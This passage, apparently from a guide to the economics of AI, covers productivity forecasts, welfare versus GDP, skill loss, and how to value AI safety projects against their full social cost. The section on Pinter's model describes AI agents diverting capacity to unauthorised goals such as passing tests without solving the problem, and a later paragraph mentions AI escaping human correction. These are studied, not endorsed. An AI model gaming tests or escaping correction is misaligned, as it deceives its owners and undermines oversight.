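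Errors in self-reports could also push a correlation towards zero, so this doesn't prove that the time produced nothing. But if the interpretation is right, the wage overstates the value of the time. A worker on a 40-hour week who saves 3.8 percent of her time gains about an hour and a half. At $25 an hour, that would be worth $38 as extra output but only $23 as free time valued at 60 percent of the wage, and probably less than that if she spends it quietly at her desk instead of at home.

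Studies of pay also suggest that gains on individual tasks shrink by the time they reach the wider economy. Rinehart describes surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 2023 and 2024, in which average time savings of 2.8 percent led to no measurable change in earnings or employment. Another study, of more than 12,000 firms in the European Union and the United States, estimated that adopting AI raised European firms' labour productivity by 4 percent. Medium and large firms received most of that gain, which was larger at firms that also spent more on staff training.

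### Why GDP and welfare come apart

GDP leaves out the Korean workers' extra leisure and most of the value of free chatbots. It also counts spending that only repairs harm. If a pensioner pays a repair shop $300 to clean up his home computer after an AI-written scam, GDP includes the $300 as output, although he is no better off than before the scam.

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy are therefore forecasts of output, even when they are right. Most start from Hulten's theorem, a result from 1978. It implies that when a task becomes cheaper, the productivity of the whole economy rises by roughly the proportional saving on the task times the task's share of all costs. For AI this becomes

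productivity gain = share of tasks affected × saving on each task × labour's share of costs

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu used this reasoning in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* to predict a gain of at most 0.66 percent over ten years. He assumed that AI could affect about 20 percent of tasks and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within the decade. He also warned that some new uses, such as algorithms for manipulating people online, could add to GDP while making people worse off.

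Later estimates are much larger because they use different inputs. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) draws on experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, in which each year of progress in AI models cut the time for a task by 8 percent. It multiplies 19.9 percent of tasks by a 175 percent rise in output per hour and by labour's 57 percent share of costs, which gives a productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years.

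Two choices account for much of the difference. Multiplying by the full 175 percent exaggerates the effect, because Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. Tamkin and McCrory used the logarithm instead, which here would give about 11 percent. The calculation also assumes that firms adopt AI for every task it could affect. Assuming they adopt it for only 23 percent of those tasks, as Acemoglu did, would bring the estimate below 3 percent, but that share is probably out of date because AI has become much cheaper and more capable. The forecast therefore depends mostly on how quickly firms change the way they work, which task experiments don't measure.

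### Effort and skill

Effort is a cost too, and AI can reduce it without changing output. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, model a worker whose total input to a task is

x = e + h(s, a)

Here e is her effort, s her skill, a the assistance from AI, and h what skill and AI contribute together. Output rises with input at a diminishing rate, and each unit of effort costs her γ, which can be thought of as the value of an hour of her time. She works until another unit of effort would add less than γ. If AI supplies part of the input, she cuts her effort by the same amount and output stays the same, unless AI and her skill together provide more input than she would have chosen. When output stays the same, the whole gain is the effort she saves, which GDP doesn't record.

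Unreliable AI can make output and welfare move in opposite directions. Suppose a report is worth $100 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, and a worker can write a correct one herself with effort she values at $30. AI can produce the report for free, but she can't check whether it is right. If AI succeeds 60 percent of the time, relying on it is worth $60 on average. Writing the report herself is worth $70 after subtracting her effort, so she writes it. If AI improves to 80 percent, relying on it is worth $80, so she stops writing. Expected output falls from $100 to $80, but welfare rises from $70 to $80.

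However, Aouad and colleagues show that, in the long run, better AI can lower output and, in some cases, welfare. In their model, skill grows with effort and fades without it, so a worker who relies on AI gradually becomes less able to do the job. The main version assumes that workers ignore the effect of today's effort on tomorrow's skill, but output can fall even when workers plan ahead.

In one trial, programmers learned a new software library with or without AI. Those who used AI were not significantly more productive, and they scored 17 percent lower on a test of what they had learned. The design of the tool can reduce this kind of loss. Rinehart describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, in which those who had practised with GPT-4 did 17 percent worse once they lost access than students who had never had it. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided the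 problem.

Fading skills are another reason to be cautious about the survey valuations. A user who doesn't notice that she is losing a skill will ask for more money to give up AI than it is worth to her.

### Risk that firms don't pay for

When a firm decides how much AI to deploy, it compares its own revenue with its own costs. Suppose a company's AI agents earn it $5 million a year and add a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost other people $1 trillion. The expected harm is $10 million a year, so deploying the agents makes society $5 million a year worse off, but the company counts only its profit. The $10 million belongs in the calculation of deployment gains as a harmful spillover.

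Firms can deploy too much AI for reasons that don't involve accidents. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models firms that automate more than is efficient because when one firm replaces workers, the resulting loss of demand is spread across all of them. In the model, better AI increases this excess automation, because a firm that automates can take a larger share of sales from its rivals while total demand doesn't grow to match. The paper doesn't claim that better AI lowers welfare overall.

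Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, applies the idea to AI agents that don't do what their owners want. Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, assumes that each firm's agent divides its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The agent cares about the firm's profit but also about its score on the other task. The more capacity agents divert across the economy, the likelier is a common disaster that destroys part of everyone's output:

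probability of disaster = 1 − e^(−ξX)

X is the total capacity diverted and ξ is how sensitive the risk is to it.

Market prices provide some protection against agents diverting capacity. Diversion makes useful AI work scarcer and lowers wages, so each remaining unit of useful work earns more and agents have more reason to do it. The fear of disaster works against this, because a disaster would destroy profits but not the agents' scores. With one set of numbers, the economy could settle with agents diverting either about 3 percent or about 87 percent of capacity, depending on what they expect other agents to do. The probability of disaster would be roughly 14 percent in the first case and 99 percent in the second.

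A firm that buys more capacity knows how its own agent will behave, but it treats wages and the risk of disaster as given. If all firms expand together, society loses in ways that none of them considered:

- Firms bid up wages, which makes useful work less profitable and leads agents to divert more capacity.
- The greater risk of disaster lowers expected profits, so agents divert more again.
- The disaster itself becomes more likely.

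In Pinter's illustration, firms install a capacity of 1. The last unit costs 0.200 and is worth 0.200 to its owner, but only 0.141 to society. Welfare is highest at a capacity of about 0.86, 14 percent less than firms choose. Cutting capacity further would lower welfare, because the lost output would outweigh the savings and the lower risk.

The 0.86 follows from numbers chosen for the illustration, so it is not an estimate of how much AI the world should have. In a version with two industries, even the direction of the result can change. Expanding AI in the industry that makes devices leaves software relatively scarce and raises its price. Agents in the software industry then have more reason to do useful work, total diversion can fall, and a little more AI capacity in the device industry raises welfare. A tax on AI capacity would help in one industry and do harm in the other. This effect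 disappears if customers can easily replace one product with the other.

No one has measured how much capacity real agents divert. Pinter collected 12 sets of plausible values from AI models, which put diversion at 1 to 7 percent of capacity and the probability of a common disaster at 0.1 to 1.3 percent. These values are guesses from the kind of system being modeled. Two of the AI models' adverse scenarios imply disaster probabilities of about 68 and 83 percent.

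In the model, if every firm pays to check its agents more closely but keeps the same capacity, welfare doesn't necessarily rise, because wages go up and useful work becomes less profitable. Pinter finds that if all firms instead move a little money from new capacity to checking, they can reduce diversion and the risk of disaster without losing useful output.

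## Comparing a safety result with its full cost

The example project's costs are in money, so its result has to be put in money too. For a project that lowers people's risk of death, analysts usually start from what people pay to avoid small risks.

Suppose each of 10,000 drivers would pay $1,000 for a car feature that lowers their own chance of dying by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and the feature would prevent one death on average. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life. It describes how people trade money against small risks to themselves, not the worth of any particular person's life.

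Shulman and Thornley write in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that American agencies mostly infer the value of a statistical life from the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to ask people directly. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives $14.2 million for analyses with a 2025 base year, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Many analysts use a round $10 million.

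The value of a cut in risk is then

fall in each person's chance of dying × number of people × value of a statistical life

If repairs to a bridge lower the chance of dying by 1 in a million for each of 50,000 commuters, expected deaths fall by 0.05 and the repairs are worth $500,000.

Shulman and Thornley apply this to catastrophes that would kill at least 5 billion people. They propose a ten-year American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters that would cost less than $400 billion, of which up to $10 billion might go to AI safety and governance. They judge that it would lower the risk of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With 9 billion people in the world, each American's risk of death would fall by at least 0.055 points, so the programme would save about 181,500 of 330 million Americans in expectation. If each life is valued at $7 million, the low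 end of the official range at the time, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting it at 7 percent a year for ten years leaves $646 billion, which is still more than the programme would cost.

The weak step is the assumption that the programme would cut the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining many worlds like ours and claiming that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Their best guess is 0.5 points. If the reduction were 0.05 points, the benefit on these cautious assumptions would be $323 billion, less than the programme's cost.

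### How much a country should spend

Jones (2025) asks what share of national income should go to lowering the risk that AI kills everyone, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* Jones starts from Covid-19, which killed about 0.3 percent of Americans and led the country to give up about 4 percent of its GDP. If AI is at least as dangerous, giving up a similar share might be reasonable, though Jones doesn't claim that the response to Covid was the right size.

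The cost in Jones's model is consumption given up. One person stands for the whole population and divides her income between consumption, c, and safety spending, x. At the end of a period of about ten years, everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. She chooses x to make this as large as possible:

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × β × V

Here u(c) is her satisfaction from consumption now, V is the value of the life she would have after the danger has passed, and β discounts it for delay. At the best choice,

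u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

The left side is the satisfaction she loses by consuming one dollar less, which is the opportunity cost of a dollar of safety spending. The right side is the reduction in extinction risk that the dollar buys, times the value of the future she might lose. If the right side is larger, she should spend more on safety.

Rearranging the condition gives a formula that needs only three numbers:

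s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The share of income spent on safety is s, and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. Jones thinks 0.01 is a plausible minimum for η. The risk, δ, is 1 percent. The last term, v, is the value of a person's remaining life divided by a year's consumption, or about 180 ($10 million over $56,000). Multiplying η, δ and v gives 1.8 percent of GDP. Gilson (2026) reports that 1 percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion, which makes the total about $560 billion.

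Jones's baseline assumes that half of the 1 percent risk can't be removed by any amount of spending, and that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the rest. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent.

| Change from Jones's baseline | Best spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk starts at 0.5 percent | 8.3% |
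| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| People also value one future generation the size of today's population | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the length of the period. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. In 65.1 percent of the runs it was best to spend at least 1 percent, and in 33.1 percent it was best to spend nothing, because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it.

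The yearly shares look too high for the assumptions behind them. Someone who gave up 15.8 percent of $56,000 for ten years would lose about $88,000 of consumption to cut her risk of dying by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units, since 180 is a number of years of consumption while s is a share of income over ten years.

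With the units matched, the quick estimate becomes about 0.18 percent of GDP a year for a decade, or $56 billion a year. With the same correction, the first dollar of safety spending in the fuller model returns only about 42 cents at Jones's baseline values, so the best amount to spend is zero. The 8.1 percent average comes from the same model and is probably too high. But if the risk starts at 5 percent, the corrected model again supports spending about 8 percent of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question.

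If the quick estimate is roughly right, there is still a case for spending much more than now after the correction. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) estimates that worldwide spending on AI safety was just over $100 million in 2024, and $56 billion is more than 500 times that.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask how much risk people should accept in return for the growth that advanced AI might bring. They find that even if AI raised growth to 30 percent a year, developing it would be worthwhile only if the immediate risk of extinction was below 0.28 percent. They also consider AI that escapes human correction and might kill everyone 50 years later, and find that the chance of such an escape would have to be below 1.2 percent. They conclude that the world spends far too little on safety, though their limits depend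 on how averse to risk people are.

### Whether ordinary safety prices fit a catastrophe

In *Existential AI risk*, Chevalier (2025) agrees with Jones that society should invest significantly against the danger, but doubts that the value of a statistical life is the right way to price that danger. That value comes from choices about car crashes and dangerous jobs, where some people die and everyone else carries on. Using it for extinction assumes that losing everyone is exactly as bad as the sum of the separate deaths. A safer car also mainly protects the person who buys it, whereas a country that prevents an AI disaster pays the whole cost and gets only part of the benefit.

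Chevalier looks at U.S. spending on protection against asteroids, which could also kill everyone. She roughly estimates that spending about $3 billion lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. That saves about 4,000 lives in expectation, at about $0.75 million per life. She compares this with a figure of $7.5 million from Jones.

Her explanations for the gap have opposite implications. If people see extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, a lower price is right. If they find tiny probabilities hard to grasp, the spending is a mistake and the standard price still holds. Government spending is weak evidence of what safety is worth, because anyone who relied on it could never find that a government was spending too little.

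The size of the payment isn't a problem for a single project. A project that cut the risk by one in a billion would cost each person one cent. Avoiding a 1 percent risk would be worth $100,000 a person, but that is more than a year's GDP per head, and few people could pay it.

### What one more researcher achieves

An analyst can look up the value of a statistical life, but according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), nobody has measured how much a year of safety research lowers the risk of catastrophe. The paper shows why this matters with a scenario in which a regulator promises to keep the monthly danger below a ceiling and to delay AI development by no more than a year. Without protection, the strongest model would pose about 57 times the permitted danger. At the assumed productivity, a laboratory that put all its compute into safety would halve the danger every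 2.9 months and reach the ceiling after about 17 months. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as assumed, no policy could keep both promises.

Hazem (2026), in *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, tried to estimate what one more early-career researcher achieves. The estimate assumes that each doubling of cumulative safety research removes 5 percent of the remaining risk. Hazem, a first-year university student, took this figure from a reader's comment on an online forum, which suggested 5 to 10 percent, and says no one has measured it. The field has about 1,100 people, who would have put in roughly 15,000 quality-adjusted researcher-years by the time advanced AI arrives.

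Under this assumption, one extra researcher-year of average quality removes

5% × log₂(1 + 1/15,000) ≈ 0.00048%

of the risk. If the risk is 1 percent, the chance of catastrophe falls by about one in 21 million. For 340 million Americans at $10 million each, that is worth about $160 million. Hazem also assumes that only 30 percent of a new researcher's contribution is additional, because somebody else might have taken the job. That would leave about $49 million, still more than 100 times a $400,000 salary.

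The doubling rule implies diminishing returns. Going from 500 researcher-years to 1,000 removes the same share of the risk as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so each researcher-year in the second step achieves half as much. Dividing the field's total achievement by its number of researchers therefore overstates what the next researcher adds.

These numbers deserve very little confidence. Hazem attributed a 0.75 percent chance of catastrophe to a forecasting group whose published estimate was 25 percent. After a member of the group pointed this out, Hazem wrote that other figures were probably wrong too. Hazem now endorses the calculation only to illustrate what sceptical assumptions imply.

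Safety research could also raise the risk. In replies to Hazem, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could cause extinction, argued that the hard part is having a positive effect at all. Another reader, Michael Dickens, believes that much past safety research did harm because it made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. An analyst can account for this with an expected value. If a project has a 60 percent chance of lowering the risk by three in a billion and a 40 percent chance of raising it by two in a billion, the expected reduction is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 2 = 1 in a billion.

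### Money that can't buy researchers

In Jones's model, risk falls smoothly as spending rises. But $560 billion would pay 1.4 million researchers $400,000 each, and the field has about 1,100 people. Although some of the money could buy compute, a sudden increase on that scale would mostly raise researchers' pay, for the reasons Goolsbee found in American science funding.

Jones's model counts all of this spending as lost consumption, although the part that pays for raises is a transfer. An analyst who lowers the estimated effect of spending because it will push up wages should therefore lower the social cost too.

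Higher salaries also can't quickly remove some limits on hiring. In late 2025 MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that technical organisations are short of senior people who can supervise juniors, even where they have the money to hire, so they look for recruits who need almost no supervision. Choosing grants takes experienced people too. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* describes a funder that expects to direct about $1 billion from its main partner into AI in 2026 but doesn't have enough staff to choose the grants.

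### Adding up the example project

The example project's central cost is $1,672,500, nearly three times its payroll.

| Line | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four researchers | $600,000 | $1,100,000 | $1,600,000 |
| 2,000 volunteer hours | $0 | $72,500 | $140,000 |
| Donated compute | $50,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Total social cost | $650,000 | $1,672,500 | $2,240,000 |

In the low case, enjoyment of the work accounts for the researchers' entire pay cut, the volunteers would have spent all their hours on leisure they liked no better, and the chips would have sat idle. In the high case, the researchers and volunteers get no enjoyment from the project, every volunteer hour replaces paid work at $70 an hour, and paying customers wanted the chips. The central column uses the middle value for the researchers, the volunteers' own answers and the list price of the compute.

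The funder bears $600,000 of the central cost. The researchers bear $500,000, because enjoyment makes up for half of their $1 million pay cut. The compute donor bears $500,000 and the volunteers bear $72,500.

The range values the researchers' outside work at exactly what it pays, so it leaves out a large uncertainty about what that work is worth. If spillovers made the work worth 50% more than it pays, the central cost would be $2,472,500. If half of the pay reflected employers bidding against each other for position, the central cost would be $872,500.

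Suppose the project lowers the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all 340 million Americans by one in a billion. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $3.4 million, and net welfare is $1,727,500. At the Department of Transportation's current figure, it is worth $4.8 million. At the $0.75 million a life that Chevalier infers from asteroid spending, it is worth $255,000, which is less than the project's full cost.

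Since nobody can check the one in a billion, it is more useful to calculate the break-even risk reduction, the smallest fall in the chance of catastrophe at which the project is worth its cost:

social cost ÷ (number of people × value of a statistical life)

The break-even for the example project is $1,672,500 ÷ $3.4 quadrillion, or about one in 2 billion. Counting only payroll gives one in 5.7 billion, which makes the project look almost three times as easy to justify. At the high cost, the break-even is about one in 1.5 billion. An analyst can then ask whether four people could plausibly achieve that much in a year.

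If Hazem's 5 percent per doubling is right and the risk is 1 percent, four researcher-years lower the risk by about 190 in a billion, far more than the project needs to break even. It would still break even if each doubling removed only 0.013 percent of the risk. Even a margin that wide doesn't make the result reliable if somebody made up an assumption behind it or if the research does harm.

### A rival with no hidden costs

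Suppose a second nonprofit also has a payroll of $600,000. Its staff have no better-paid offers, and it uses no volunteers or donated compute, so its social cost equals its payroll. It achieves 60% of the example project's result.

| | Example project | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Social cost | $1,672,500 | $600,000 |
| Value of the result | $3,400,000 | $2,040,000 |
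| Result per dollar of payroll | $5.67 | $3.40 |
| Net welfare | $1,727,500 | $1,440,000 |
| Result per dollar of social cost | $2.03 | $3.40 |

The example project ranks above its rival per funder dollar and on net welfare, but below it per dollar of social cost. If both can go ahead, a government that wants the most net welfare should support both, since each is worth more than it costs. The comparison matters only when the government has to choose between them.

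If only one project can go ahead, for instance because both need the same unreleased model, net welfare is the right measure. Choosing the example project adds $1,072,500 of social cost and $1.36 million of value, so the extra cost is only just worth paying. The rival project would be the better choice if the example project's full result were worth less than about $2.7 million, or if the example project's social cost were above $1.96 million, which is well within the range.

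For a funder with a fixed budget of $600,000, the return of $5.67 per dollar leaves out $1,072,500 that other people give up. Subtracting those costs before dividing gives $3.88 per funder dollar, against $3.40 for the rival. The example project still leads, but by 14 percent instead of 67 percent. The adjusted figure is the right one for a funder who cares about everybody affected.

If the people and chips could run more projects like the rival, the result per dollar of social cost is the right guide. Resources worth $1,672,500 would run almost 2.8 such projects, which together would achieve about 1.7 times the example project's result. But this requires more capable people who have no better offers, and they may not exist.

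Donors who care equally about lives everywhere could also give to global health charities. A reader of Impatient_Longtermist's summary objected that the charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health programmes, save a life for about $5,000, so the $600,000 payroll would save 120 people. A one-in-a-billion cut in the risk of losing all 8 billion people alive saves 8 lives in expectation, so a project can pass the American test and still be a poor use of a donor's money. To save as many people alive today as the health charities would, the project would have to lower the risk by 15 in a billion. The 190 in a billion from the doubling rule would easily be enough, and counting future generations would reduce the cut needed. The $10 million measures what Americans would pay for their own safety, but a donor who funds the project gives up the chance to save someone else's life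 for every $5,000 or so spent.

### When the benefits dwarf the costs

Under the 5 percent assumption, the example project's result is worth about $650 million, nearly 400 times its social cost. Raising the cost from $650,000 to $2.24 million reduces the net gain by about a quarter of 1 percent. Almost any competent safety project would pass this test, so it doesn't help a funder choose between projects.

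The four researchers can still work on only one project at a time. If the funder could have placed them on another safety team with the same compute, the opportunity cost is the best work they would have done there. If that work would have been worth 90 percent as much, the funder gives up about $585 million of safety work to gain $650 million, a net gain of about $65 million. If it would have been worth 110 percent as much, the project leaves society about $65 million worse off, even though its value is almost 400 times its commercial cost. The researchers' $400,000 offers don't affect either result.

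This holds only if the other safety work was a real possibility. If the researchers would otherwise have taken commercial jobs, the original cost of $1,672,500 is right. Funders therefore need to ask candidates which other safety posts they are considering, and ask those teams whom they would hire instead.

The scarce input may also be one that costs the project little money. If a senior researcher can supervise four newcomers well, adding a fifth may worsen the research enough that the loss exceeds the newcomer's salary. When supervisors' time is the limit, a funder should compare projects by their results per hour of supervision, and the alternative to each project is training the newcomers its supervisor would otherwise have taken on.

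### Common errors and how to spot them

Each of these mistakes leaves a recognisable sign in a finished valuation. The dollar figures are those of the example project.

| Error | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Adding payroll to forgone output | The four researchers cost $2.2 million, or $550,000 each, more than any of them could earn |
| Adding the pay cut as a separate cost | A $1 million line for lost salary beside $1.6 million of forgone output |
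| Treating payroll as the whole cost | The total matches the nonprofit's accounts, with volunteers and donated chips at zero |
| Counting enjoyment twice | The researchers cost $1.1 million, and a $500,000 staff gain also appears among the benefits |
| Counting concern for others as a gain to the researcher | Staff never lose from a pay cut, however large |
| Adding the volunteers' replacement cost to the benefits | An extra $120,000, even though the result already includes their work |
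| Pricing compute without asking who else wanted it | A list price or a zero, with no evidence about the chips' other uses |
| Allowing for a replacement on one side only | A small gain in safety work set against a whole outside salary |
| Subtracting a price from consumer surplus again | Subscription fees listed as a cost to users whose gain is already net of them |
| Treating a relative cut in risk as percentage points | A 5 percent cut in a 1 percent risk entered as 5 points, which makes the benefit 100 times too large |
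| Giving the next researcher the field's average value | Benefits that rise in step with headcount, however large the field becomes |
| Mixing populations | Benefits to 8 billion people set against costs in one country |
| Ranking by ratio when only one project can go ahead | A winner with the smaller net gain |
| Comparing safety researchers only with commercial jobs | A benefit hundreds of times the cost, and no mention of the other safety team that wanted them |
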